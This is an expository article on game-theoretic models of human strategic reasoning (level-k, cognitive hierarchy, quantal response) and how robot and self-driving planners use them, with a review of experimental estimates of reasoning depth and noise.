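# AI planning with the wrong model of human strategic reasoning

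## How strategic reasoning is modelled and how a planner uses the model

A machine that acts among people has to predict what they will do. A self-driving car joining a motorway must predict whether the driver behind will brake, and a bidding program must predict what the other bidders will offer. These people are also thinking about what others will do, possibly including the machine, so the prediction depends on how far they take this reasoning and how reliably they act on it. The machine's assumption about how people choose is its *human model*. Its *planner* picks the actions with the best expected result given that model, so a wrong model can lead to a wrong plan. The main human models of this kind come from economists who study how people play simple games, and roboticists have since adopted them for planning.

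### The guessing game

The usual introduction to the subject is a game of guessing two thirds of the average. Each member of a large group simultaneously writes down a number from 0 to 100. Whoever comes closest to two thirds of the group's average wins a fixed prize, and people who tie split it. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, used this game to study how people reason about one another.

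A player who doesn't think about the others might write any number. If everyone does that, the average will be near 50, so a player who expects this should write about 33. A player who expects the others to write 33 should write 22, and one who expects 22 should write 15. After n steps the number is 50 × (2/3)ⁿ. Nagel calls n the *depth of reasoning*, and these players are called level 0 (50), level 1 (33), level 2 (22) and level 3 (15). A player's own number also counts towards the average, so in a group of 16 whose other members average 50, the number that exactly matches the target is 32.6, but Nagel ignores the difference.

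In economics, a *game* consists of the players, the actions open to each, and a *payoff* to each player for every combination of actions. A *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the others will do. In the guessing game, the best response to a belief that the others average 50 is about 33. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The guessing game has only one, in which everybody writes 0. In any other set of strategies, two thirds of the average is below the highest number written, so the player who wrote that number would have a better chance with a lower one.

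Nagel distinguishes a second route down to 0. A player can start from the top of the range and reason that two thirds of the average can never exceed 67, so no sensible person writes more than that. If nobody does, then nothing above 44 makes sense, then nothing above 30, and so on. This route gives 67, 44, 30 where the level-by-level route gives 33, 22, 15, so an experimenter can in principle tell from the numbers which route people took.

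Real players rarely write 0. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, explain this by splitting equilibrium into two requirements. Each player must choose the best action given her beliefs, and her beliefs must match what the others do. Someone who writes 22 when everyone else writes 40 has met the first requirement but not the second. The behavioural models below differ in which requirement they relax.

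### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

The *level-k* model keeps perfect choice and gives up correct beliefs. Write s₀ for what a level-0 player does and BR for best response. Then

sₖ = BR(sₖ₋₁) for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Every player above level 0 believes that everyone else is exactly one level down. To predict how a population will behave, the modeller averages the behaviour of the levels, weighted by the share of people at each. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, use a version with levels 0, 1 and 2, in which a player above level 0 has some fixed chance of doing something other than the best response. Players in this version don't allow for other people's errors.

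Every higher level depends on the choice of s₀. The common default is that a level-0 player picks every action with equal probability, but this is a convention that suits some settings badly. A driver who ignores the other cars, for example, still does not turn the wheel at random. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) models a person and a robot steering the same machine, with a level-0 human who pursues the task competently but as if the robot contributed nothing. The level-1 robot best responds to that human, and each later policy responds to the other side's latest policy. When level 0 is this purposeful, it is less obvious what makes it level 0. In *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) propose that behaviour is strategic only if it takes some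 account of the player's own payoffs and can change when other people's payoffs change but her own do not. The level-0 human who ignores the robot does not meet this definition, and so can serve as level 0.

The *cognitive hierarchy* of Camerer and colleagues changes what a thinker believes. A player who takes k steps does not suppose that everyone else takes k − 1. She supposes that the others are spread over all the lower steps, in the right proportions relative to each other. If f(h) is the true share of people who take h steps, her belief about that share is

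gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)] for h < k, and zero otherwise.

She best responds to that mixture. Her mistake is to leave out everyone who thinks as hard as she does or harder. For the shares themselves, Camerer and colleagues use the Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where the single parameter τ is the average number of steps. Their reason is that each further step costs more working memory than the one before, so the ratio of k-step thinkers to (k−1)-step thinkers ought to fall as k rises. If it falls in proportion to 1/k, the Poisson distribution follows.

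Suppose τ = 1.5. About 22% of people then take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 13% take three. A two-step player believes that everyone else takes fewer steps than she does, with 40% taking none and 60% taking one. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and writes 26.7, where a level-2 player writes 22.2. A three-step player writes 23.9, where a level-3 player writes 14.8. Extra steps change the answer much less than in level-k because the players' beliefs differ. As k grows, a cognitive-hierarchy player's beliefs about the population become more accurate, until one more step changes nothing. A level-5 player in the level-k model is convinced that everybody else is at level 4, which is further from the truth than what a level-1 player believes.

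### Quantal response

*Quantal response* gives up perfect choice. The idea goes back to psychologists who modelled how people judge which of two lights is brighter or which of two sounds is louder, a judgement that gets less reliable as the two get closer. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe the step from there to games, which consists of putting expected payoffs where the brightness was. In the most common form, the *logit* form, the probability of action a is

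P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / Σ exp(λ·u(b)), summing over all available actions b,

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a given the player's beliefs. The parameter λ is the *precision*. At zero the player chooses at random, and as λ grows very large the formula turns into an exact best response. In between, better actions are more likely but not certain, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Suppose that there are two actions and one pays 1 more than the other. With λ = 0.2 the player takes the better one 55% of the time, and with λ = 2 she takes it 88% of the time. If the gap is 5, the figures are 73% and over 99.9%.

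The formula's predictions depend on the units of the payoffs, as Wright and Leyton-Brown point out in their 2013 paper. Adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing, but multiplying every payoff by a constant changes the predictions. If the same stakes are counted in cents instead of dollars, the gaps between payoffs are a hundred times larger, and the formula predicts that a player with λ = 2 will make almost no mistakes. A value of λ therefore means little without the units. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which uses the formula to generate simulated opponents for language models, deals with this by first rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1.

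So far the formula covers one person's choice, and u(a) still depends on what she believes about the others. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, required those beliefs to be correct. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, everyone responds noisily, everyone knows this, and the probabilities that people expect match the ones that their noisy responses produce. In an example with payoffs from Goeree and colleagues, two players each choose between two locations. The first pays 5/3 − p, where p is the probability that the other player goes there too, and the second always pays 0.5. The first location is better whatever p is, so in the Nash equilibrium both go there for certain. Suppose instead that both respond by the logit formula with λ = 2. If each believes that the other goes to the first location 71% of the time, its advantage is about 0.45,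 and the formula then gives a 71% probability of going there. This is the only value of p for which the players' beliefs are correct.

As the noise in players' choices shrinks, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria. Camerer and colleagues describe their cognitive hierarchy model as the reverse of this one, since its players respond optimally to beliefs that may be wrong, whereas players in a quantal response equilibrium have correct beliefs but choose imperfectly. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) extends the model for games that mix people and AI systems. It drops the standard assumption that players' random deviations are independent of each other.

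It is also possible to relax both demands at once. The *quantal level-k* model, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, has the ladder of level-k with a noisy response on every rung. Write QBR(s; λ) for the logit response to s with precision λ. In the form that Wright and Leyton-Brown give,

s₀ = every action equally likely

s₁ = QBR(s₀; λ₁)

s₂ = QBR(ŝ₁; λ₂), where ŝ₁ = QBR(s₀; λ̂₁)

The hats mark what a level-2 player *believes* about level 1. She knows that level-1 players make mistakes, but she may be wrong about how often, so λ̂₁ need not equal λ₁. The model has five parameters, including the shares of level-1 and level-2 players. Roboticists tend to use a simpler model, sₖ = QBR(sₖ₋₁; λ), with as many levels as they choose to compute. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023), a paper on autonomous driving, uses this recursion and replaces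 the payoff of a single choice with the total reward a driver can expect from that action in the current traffic situation.

### Depth, noise and what people want

Depth and noise are different quantities, though either can keep people away from the equilibrium. If a level-1 player's precision rises without limit, she writes 33 every time, which is no nearer to 0 than before. A careless player who takes more steps of reasoning still makes errors, but around 15 instead of 33. Wright and Leyton-Brown call depth "limited iterative strategic thinking" and noise "cost-proportional errors", and quantal level-k has a separate parameter for each.

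Reasoning depth and noise are also distinct from what the person is trying to achieve. Someone who writes 100 in the guessing game may reason well but enjoy distorting the average. Similarly, a driver who fails to brake for a merging car may not have considered what the car was about to do, which is a matter of depth. She may have meant to brake but reacted slowly, which is noise. Or she may be late for work and willing to force the car to give way, in which case her payoffs differ from the ones in the car's model. The car observes the same behaviour in each case, but should predict different behaviour from her at the next junction. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) treats a driver's rewards and her reasoning level as separate unknowns to infer from driving data.

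In practice, the separation is less clean than in the definitions. Quantal response depends on λ multiplied by the payoffs, so a person with strong preferences and low precision can look exactly like one with weak preferences and high precision. Many robotics papers omit λ. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) makes the probability of a human plan proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which is logit quantal response with the precision included in the scale of the rewards. Noise can also stand in for depth. Stahl and Wilson preferred to interpret a low λ̂₁ as a level-2 player's awareness that some of the people around her are at level 0. On that reading, a parameter that appears to measure carelessness partly reflects the presence of people who do not reason about others.

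### From a human model to a plan

Write r for a plan that the robot could follow, h for what the human might do, and R(r, h) for the robot's reward if both happen. The human model supplies P(h | r), the probability of each human action if the robot follows r. The planner goes through its candidate plans, works out

Σₕ P(h | r) · R(r, h)

for each, and picks the plan with the highest total.

The merging car can merge now or wait, and waiting is worth 3. Merging is worth 10 if the driver behind brakes and −20 if she holds her speed. The car estimates that, once a car is in front of her, braking is worth 2 more to her than holding speed. With λ = 1, the logit formula gives an 88% chance that she brakes, so merging is worth 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 20, or about 6.4, and the car merges. With λ = 0.5 and the same goals for both the car and the driver, the chance that she brakes is 73%, so merging is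 worth about 1.9 and the car waits.

A robot usually takes only the first action of its plan, looks at what the human did, and plans again from there. Dragan recommends this even for very crude human models because people always deviate from the prediction eventually.

The planner still needs a way to estimate P(h | r). The simplest approach ignores r. The robot forecasts what people will do, holds the forecast fixed, and plans around them, which *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) calls "predict then plan". This takes little computation, but it treats people as moving obstacles. A car that plans this way cannot represent that the driver behind might brake *because* it merges. At the other extreme, the robot could solve the whole game and assume that the human plays her part of a Nash equilibrium. Dragan gives three reasons against this: the computation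 is intractable, a game between parties with different goals usually has many equilibria and the robot would not know which one the human had in mind, and people do not make everyday decisions this way.

Planning with a level-k human model resembles "predict then plan". When everyone chooses at the same time, a level-1 person responds to her idea of a level-0 robot, not to the robot's real plan. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, a planner facing a roomful of level-1 players predicts that they will guess 33 whatever it guesses itself, so it guesses 22. A planner whose human model is level k therefore plays as level k + 1. The robot can influence the human only if the interaction unfolds over time and she sees some of the robot's behaviour before she acts.

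The *leader-follower assumption* builds that influence in. One party commits to a plan, and the other sees it and best responds. (Economists speak of a Stackelberg game.) With the robot as leader, and H(r, h) for the human's own reward,

h(r) = the action h that maximises H(r, h)

and the robot picks the r that maximises R(r, h(r)). In the notation above, P(h | r) puts all its weight on a single reply, but the reply now changes with the plan. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave a car a planner of this type, with a human reward function learned from driving data. A car that plans like this can merge in front of someone in order to slow her down, since the slowing down is part of what it predicts.

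The assumption requires the human to respond to a trajectory that the robot has only planned so far. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), who use the assumption themselves, remark in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* that it amounts to supposing "the human can read the robot's mind". The human reasons only one step, from the robot's plan to her own best reply, but unusually, her belief about the robot is always right. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) object that a pure follower accommodates the car's whole future path without trying to influence it, and that seeing or exactly predicting that path is realistic only over very short periods. Who leads is a further assumption. The controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes the choice of leader as a yes-or-no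 input, and assumes that a follower with several equally good replies will choose the one best for the leader.

Fisac and colleagues partly relax the assumption. Their human sees only the car's current action at each time step and responds noisily. The planner starts at the last step of a horizon of a few seconds. For each action the car could take there, it uses the logit formula to turn the human's payoffs into probabilities of her actions, then averages the car's reward over them. It picks the car's best action and records the resulting value of the situation for each party. It then moves back one step, adds those values to the immediate rewards, and repeats the procedure until it reaches the present. Because the human's values also include later rewards, she takes account of what the car will do next, and the car takes account of her doing so.

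### Wrong parameters and wrong families

A human model is usually a family of models with adjustable parameters, such as an average reasoning depth τ, a precision λ, or a set of weights θ on the things a driver might care about. It can be wrong in two ways. The milder is a badly set parameter, as when a planner uses the Poisson cognitive hierarchy with τ = 3 for people for whom 1.5 would be right. The planner's predictions will be off, but the family contains the right value, and the planner can learn it from enough observations of the right kind.

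A human model is *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters matches how people behave. For the leader-follower planner, Swamy and colleagues say this means that real people will not act as the formula for h(r) predicts for *any* θ. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), a paper in economic theory, gives a more general definition, in which a player's model is misspecified, roughly, if the set of probability distributions she considers does not include the true one. Suppose everyone in a guessing game writes the day of the month on which they were born. The numbers will be spread more or less evenly from 1 to 31, with none above 31, and no mixture of levels or value of λ produces that pattern.

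Whether an error is a wrong setting or a wrong family depends on how the modeller defined the family. If a planner has "level 1" built in, level-2 people are outside its family, but if k is adjustable, they are covered by a different setting. Adding parameters can bring more people inside the family, but the list has to end somewhere. The robot of Ascencio Trejo and colleagues stores a bank of level-k policies and updates a probability for each as it observes the person's effect on the machine. They state that the result describes the person relative to the bank and cannot identify behaviour outside it. Because the probabilities always add up to one, the robot still represents a person who resembles none of the policies as a blend of them.

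A misspecified model therefore gives no automatic warning. A quantal level-k model fitted to the birthday guessers will return the best-fitting shares and precisions, and these will look ordinary. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) studies robots that learn what people want, and explains that a robot with the wrong set of hypotheses may still account for a person's behaviour fairly well and attribute the rest to slight noise. This is more likely with a richer set, because some hypothesis will nearly always fit a single demonstration. When the fit is visibly poor, the robot's method cannot show whether the fault lies in its list of things the person might want or in its assumption about how people act on what they want.

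## How deeply people reason in experiments

A planner that uses a level-k or quantal response model needs numbers for how many steps of reasoning people take and how precisely they choose. Economists have estimated both since the 1990s, mostly by paying strangers to play a game once, with no chance to learn from the result.

### Guesses in the classroom

Nagel ran the guessing game with 166 students, in ten sessions of 15 to 18 people. The target was half the average in three sessions, two thirds in four sessions, and four thirds in the other three. The closest guess won 20 Deutschmarks, then about $13.

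When the target was two thirds of the average, the average first guess was 36.7, so the best guess was near 25. When the target was half the average, the average guess was 27.1. Nobody in these seven sessions wrote 0, and only 6% wrote a number below 10. To see whether the guesses followed the levels, Nagel counted how many fell in an interval around each level's number. With a target of two thirds, for example, level 1 covered 30 to 37 and level 2 covered 20 to 25. Almost half of the guesses were in the intervals for levels 1 and 2, and few fell in the gap between them. At most 10% were at level 3 or beyond.

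The clusters moved when the target changed, as level-k predicts. They also showed that most people start reasoning from 50 rather than from the top of the range. When the target is four thirds of the average, a player who starts from 100 stays at 100, but the median guess was 66, almost exactly the level-1 answer from a start of 50.

Two steps of reasoning were enough to do well in the two-thirds sessions, where the best guess fell in the level-2 interval, as did the guesses of about a quarter of the players. Someone who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost.

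Each group played four rounds, and Nagel wrote all the guesses and their average on the blackboard after each one. The guesses fell quickly, and in one two-thirds session the median went from 35 to 17, then 9, then 3. Nagel measured people's steps of reasoning again, starting from the previous round's average instead of from 50. Across the sessions with a target below the average, the most common depth was two steps in every round. People were taking the same two steps from a lower starting point. Nagel found that a simple learning rule described the changes better: people whose guess had been too high, relative to the average before it, aimed lower next time, and vice versa. About 73% of the adjustments fitted this rule. A planner that sees people approach an equilibrium therefore can't conclude that they are reaching it by reasoning.

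### The 11–20 game

About half of the first guesses in Nagel's experiment were not near level 1 or 2, and even a guess of 22 could be a hunch. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game that makes the levels easier to identify. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

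Level 0 asks for 20, the obvious request for someone who isn't thinking about the other player. Level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17. These answers don't depend on extreme beliefs. A level-2 player should ask for 18 as long as she thinks there is more than a 52.5% chance that the other player will ask for 19. In the guessing game, any doubt about the others shifts the best number.

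Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. In equilibrium, half of the requests would be for 15 or 16. Only 7% of the students chose those amounts, and 74% asked for 17, 18 or 19. In written explanations afterwards, almost all of those who had asked for 17 to 19 described level-k reasoning. Most of those who had asked for less said they had guessed, and only one described four steps.

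People may stop at 17 because each further step gives up another guaranteed shekel. Arad and Rubinstein tested this with a version in which every number except 20 guaranteed the same 17 shekels, so going deeper cost nothing extra. The 53 students who played it did not go deeper. Arad and Rubinstein conclude that people stop because they don't expect others to take more than two steps. They connect this to a finding by psychologists that most people cannot understand a sentence with four nested thoughts, such as "A thinks that B thinks that A thinks that B thinks..."

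Players can sensibly request 17, 18 or 19 without counting steps, because these requests give up little and have a fair chance of winning the bonus. This makes the game a less clean measure of depth than it seems when it places nearly everyone between 0 and 3. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, separated step counting from this simpler explanation by rearranging the numbers. Their players saw ten boxes in a row and won the bonus by choosing the box immediately to the left of the other player's. With the numbers in increasing order, this is the original game, and 77% of choices were at levels 1 to 3. In the most extreme rearrangement, the row ran from 19 down to 11 and ended with 20. The level-1 choice, next to the 20, was worth only 11, and the 19 was at the far left, nine steps away.

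Level-k predicts that people will choose the same positions as before, but many chose the 19 instead. It is implausible that they had suddenly started taking nine steps of reasoning. A request for 19 gives up one unit compared with the safe 20 and wins the bonus if the other player picks the neighbouring box, so it is a good bet for someone who expects other people's choices to be scattered.

Goeree and colleagues fitted several models to the original game and used them, without refitting, to predict five variations. On their scale, 0% is as accurate as assuming random choice and 100% is as accurate as knowing the true frequencies in advance. Four versions of level-k scored between 17% and 60%. Quantal response equilibrium scored 79%, and *noisy introspection*, a model in which each level responds noisily to the noisy level below it, scored 81%. The experimenters also asked people how many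 of the 23 others in the room would choose each box. More than four fifths of the answers were spread over three to seven boxes. All four versions of level-k predicted these answers less well than the assumption that people expected every box to be chosen equally often. People evidently know that others make mistakes, and a human model that leaves this out can look accurate in one game and fail in a slightly different one.

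### Pooling ten experiments

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared the models on a wider range of games, pooling ten published datasets with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. To guard against models that fit existing data but predict new data badly, they divided the games into ten groups, set each model's parameters on nine, and scored its predictions on the tenth. They did this for each group in turn and repeated the procedure ten times with different divisions.

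In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person had chosen, so Wright and Leyton-Brown added some random play to the equilibrium model. In the best fit, well over half of the model's prediction was random. Among the behavioural models, those with payoff-sensitive noise, which makes larger mistakes less likely, but no limit on depth of reasoning predicted best on some datasets. Those with limited depth but no such noise predicted best on others. Quantal level-k, which has both features, predicted best on the pooled data and was the best or close to it on most of the individual datasets.

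In the fitted quantal level-k model, 32% of people were at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. Studies that use these models usually assume that almost no one is at level 0. A high estimate can mean that the model is misspecified and counts behavior it cannot explain as level 0. But Wright and Leyton-Brown found many level-0 people even in models that accounted for errors separately. They therefore want researchers to take seriously the possibility that a substantial share of people do not reason about the other player.

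At the fitted precisions, when the payoffs of two actions differ by 10 cents, a level-1 person chooses the better one 83% of the time, but a level-2 person expects her to do so only 62% of the time. This may be real pessimism, or it may reflect an awareness of level-0 people, as Stahl and Wilson suggested. Wright and Leyton-Brown tried 29 variations of the model, and in the simplest good ones, people had correct beliefs about others' precision and about the mix of levels below them, which supports the second explanation.

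Estimates of average depth depend on how a model handles noise. Camerer and colleagues suggested an average of τ = 1.5 steps for the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, but Wright and Leyton-Brown's detailed analysis puts τ between 0.70 and 0.76 (their introduction gives 0.51 to 0.59). At 0.73, nearly half of all people would take no steps. But everyone above level 0 in this model chooses perfectly, so the model can account for mistakes only by adding level-0 people. Adding logit noise to the same hierarchy raised Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate to 1.12 and cut the share of people taking no steps to a third. A planner that takes its depth estimate from one model and its noise estimate from another may count the same mistakes twice.

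### Two thousand games

Even 142 games are a small sample of the situations two people can face, and economists often designed them with a particular theory in mind. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues had a computer generate the games instead. Each player has two actions, and every payoff is a whole number from 1 to 50. They kept only games with at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and reduced the share of games in which one action is better whatever the other player does. This left 1,208 games, or 2,416 counting each player's side separately.

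In December 2023, 4,673 Americans each played 20 of these games online, against a new opponent every time and without learning any results until the end. They made 93,460 choices. Each person earned $2 plus a cent for every point they scored in one randomly chosen game.

In one of the games the models have to predict, the row player chooses between A and B, and the column player chooses between C and D. The row player's payoff is the first number in each cell.

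| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

A level-1 row player expects C and D to be equally likely, so A is worth 23.5 to her and B is worth 24.5. A level-2 row player expects C, because C is the better choice for a column player who thinks A and B are equally likely. That makes A worth 17 and B worth 34. Both players favour B, but if their choices are noisy, the level-1 player will choose A almost as often because the difference is only one point, while the level-2 player will nearly always choose B because the difference is 17 points.

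Zhu and colleagues score models by their *completeness*. The bottom of the scale is a model that predicts a 50:50 split in every game. The top is a neural network that takes the eight payoffs of a game and predicts what share of people will choose A. It contains no theory of how people reason, only patterns that it has learned from other games in the dataset. For a measure of error such as the mean squared error, the formula is

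completeness = (error of 50:50 − error of the model) / (error of 50:50 − error of the network)

and the final score averages this with the same calculation for R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. Level-1 reasoning with quantal response and risk aversion has a mean squared error of 0.0218, against 0.0875 for 50:50 and 0.0073 for the network. That gives 0.0657 / 0.0802, or 82%. The figure does not mean that the model predicts 82% of choices correctly. It means that the model achieves 82% of the improvement that the network achieves.

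The network's accuracy is a reasonable but imperfect estimate of the best any model could do. Its predictions typically miss the observed share by 8.5 percentage points. Even the true probabilities would typically miss by 6 or 7 points through chance, because about 39 people faced each side of each game.

The published paper gives Nash equilibrium a completeness of 22%. The preprint, by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), gives 24%, and the other headline figures are the same in both. Both figures make the equilibrium look more accurate than it does on squared error, because Zhu and colleagues based its score on R² alone. The equilibrium predicts that everyone will choose the same action in most games, which produces large squared errors when a third of people do something else. On squared error, it does worse than predicting 50:50 every time, and its completeness would be about −94%. The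 preprint's supplement lists the squared errors for every model, and the table below gives their square roots in percentage points.

| Model | Typical miss (percentage points) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 in every game | 30 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 40 | 24% |
| Level 1 with noise | 16 | 77.5% |
| Level 2 with noise | 16 | 76.5% |
| Level 3 with noise | 17 | 75% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 16 | 76.5% |
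| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 15 | 82% |
| Level 2 with noise, risk aversion and separate beliefs about others' noise | 13 | 86% |
| The same, with both kinds of noise depending on the game | 10 | 96% |
| The same, with the mix of levels also depending on the game | 10 | 97% |
| Neural network | 8.5 | 100% |

Adding noise to a model matters far more here than choosing the right depth of reasoning. Once a model includes noise, it makes little difference whether people are assumed to take one, two or three steps or to respond to each other in a full equilibrium. This is partly because each player has only two actions, so the same action is often better at different depths. The data can't show that people take two steps rather than one or three.

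The largest remaining gain comes from letting the noise depend on the game. Zhu and colleagues kept the equations of the level-2 model but used neural networks to set, from each game's payoffs, how precisely a person chooses and how precisely she thinks the other player chooses. Completeness rose from 86% to 96%. Letting only the person's own precision vary gave 94%, while letting only the precision she attributes to the other player vary gave 74%. How well people carry out their own choice changes most from game to game. On average, their own precision was more than eight times as high as the precision they attributed to others (9.28 against 1.09). Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimates for level-2 people show a similar ratio, about eleven to one.

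To learn what makes a game hard, Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the payoffs that go with low precision. Choices were more precise when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. They were less precise when the payoffs varied widely, when one player could earn much more than the other, when finding the equilibrium took more steps, and when each action was better in some cases and worse in others. Zhu and colleagues combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new people. In games with a high index, people's choices responded less to differences in payoff. People also took longer and were less sure that they had chosen well, though both correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24. The features explain only about a third of the variation in precision, so a planner that used the index could predict only roughly when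 people would make more mistakes.

### How much noise can explain

Letting the noise vary raises the old objection that quantal response can fit anything if it has enough freedom. The model assumes that a person adds a random error to the payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest total. The logit formula follows from one particular distribution of these errors. Suppose instead that the modeller can choose any distribution, and that 70% of people choose action B even though action A pays 10 more. The modeller can set the error on A to zero and the error on B to +20 with probability 0.7 and −46.7 with probability 0.3. The errors average zero, and B has the higher total 70% of the time. Doing this for every player, with the observed frequencies as everyone's beliefs, produces a quantal response equilibrium.

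Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok made this objection in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008). They showed that without restrictions on the errors, the equilibrium can match any behaviour in any single game, so a good fit is no evidence for it. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey responded by requiring that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, and that raising an action's payoff makes people more likely to choose it. The first requirement excludes the example above, in which most people choose the worse action.

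The logit formula obeys both rules, but it is very flexible if the modeller picks a new precision for every game. With two actions, it can then match any share between 50% and 100% for the action it ranks higher, so it fails only when it ranks the actions wrongly. Zhu and colleagues' networks predicted the precision from each game's payoffs, and the completeness of 96% comes from games that the networks had not seen. That score would mean little if the researchers had picked a new precision for every game. When they trained the model on the main experiment and tested it on the 500 new games, it again missed by about 10 percentage points.

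The rearranged 11–20 games are a stricter test, because Goeree and colleagues used the noise value from one game to predict play in five others. Quantal response equilibrium could have failed there, as most versions of level-k did. The objection therefore applies to the common practice of fitting the model to a single game and reporting how close the fit was. It is much weaker against predictions for new games, which are what a planner needs.

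### Whether a person has a depth

The evidence is mixed on whether a person's level is a lasting trait that a machine could measure once and then rely on. Wright and Leyton-Brown cite several studies in which people's apparent levels were surprisingly stable from one game to the next, though they also think it reasonable that depth would depend on the game. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber tested this in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (2015) by having the same people play two families of games. Levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other. People's levels in one family did not predict their levels in the other, or even which of two people would reason more deeply.

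Measurement may be part of the problem. Arad and Rubinstein comment that one of the games in that study has no obvious starting point for level 0, and that a fourth-level choice in it looks the same as equilibrium play. If researchers assign people the wrong levels in that game, the levels will not match those from another game, even if each person has a stable depth of reasoning.

People are not very consistent within a single game either. Goeree and colleagues had each person play the same game three times, without feedback, in different parts of a session. About 27% made the same choice all three times, and about 25% made a different choice every time. Noise would produce some of this inconsistency. But if everybody were alike and differed only by chance, as in quantal response equilibrium, only 6% would have made the same choice all three times. Noisy introspection, which gives each person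 a fixed level, predicts 16%. So people do seem to differ in lasting ways, at least over an hour in the same kind of game, but one observed choice is weak evidence about the next.

A small change to the rules can also change how deeply a whole population reasons. In another version of the 11–20 game, Arad and Rubinstein also gave the bonus to a player who asked for 20 when the other player asked for 11. This rule draws attention to 20, though it should make almost no difference because hardly anyone asks for 11. The share of students asking for 19 rose from 12% to 47%, while the share asking for 17 fell from 32% to 10%. Among those who asked for 17, 18 or 19, the average level fell from 2.3 to 1.5. The versions were handed out at random in the same classrooms, so the change did not come from differences between groups of people. Students who expected more of the others to choose 20 had less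 reason to go below 19.

Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta have a theory of why depth of reasoning varies, which Goeree and colleagues mention as an alternative to fixed levels. In this theory, people act as if they compare the value of one more round of reasoning with the mental effort it takes. The value depends on the stakes, so the same person should think further when the prize is larger. She may also act on fewer steps than she can follow. If she can follow four steps but believes her opponent will take only one, she should stop at two. In Alaoui and Penta's experiments with a variant of the 11–20 game, people reasoned further for a larger bonus and acted at lower levels against opponents they thought less sophisticated.

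If this is right, the level of reasoning a person shows is only a lower limit on what she can do. Suppose an AI sees someone reason one step in a low-stakes task against a partner she thinks is careless. The AI has no grounds to expect her to reason only one step when the stakes rise or when she changes her mind about the partner.

### What a planner can assume

Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend the Poisson cognitive hierarchy with logit noise for predicting how strangers will play an unfamiliar game, starting from τ = 1.12 and λ = 0.20. This value of τ means that 33% of people take no steps of reasoning, 37% take one, 20% take two and 10% take more. They advise refitting both numbers for each application because groups differ.

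The average depth is uncertain, but only moderately so. Estimates from pooled data run from well under one step to just over one. Arad and Rubinstein got 2.36 when they fitted the Poisson hierarchy to the 11–20 game, whose format makes it natural to count steps. A planner could reasonably spread its probabilities over this range, giving most weight to levels 0, 1 and 2. It has little reason to expect equilibrium play from people who are new to a situation. If the same people face the situation repeatedly and see the results, Nagel's later rounds suggest that their behaviour may move towards equilibrium, and a planner that kept predicting first-round play would become less accurate.

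The precision, λ, transfers much less well between settings. Wright and Leyton-Brown measured it for each cent of expected earnings. Zhu and colleagues paid for only one game in twenty, so a point in their experiment was worth a twentieth of a cent on average, and the largest possible gap between two actions, 49 points, was worth about 2.5 cents. With λ = 0.20, the logit formula predicts that at most 62% of people would choose the better action at that gap, but people typically split about 80 to 20. They were apparently responding to the numbers on the screen rather than the money, so converting the stakes into a common currency does not give a planner the right λ. The planner has to estimate λ from behaviour in the task itself, and λ will probably be lower where the choice is complicated.

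The distribution of reasoning levels in the population is a better starting estimate of a particular person's level than a measurement from another task. The planner can then update that estimate as it observes her actions.

All these figures come from people who were playing other people and could see every payoff in the instructions or in a table. Zhu and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, the outcomes and the other party's intentions are often ambiguous. A driver deciding whether to let a car in has no table of payoffs, and may behave differently towards a machine than towards a person.

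## How a wrong model of people becomes a wrong plan

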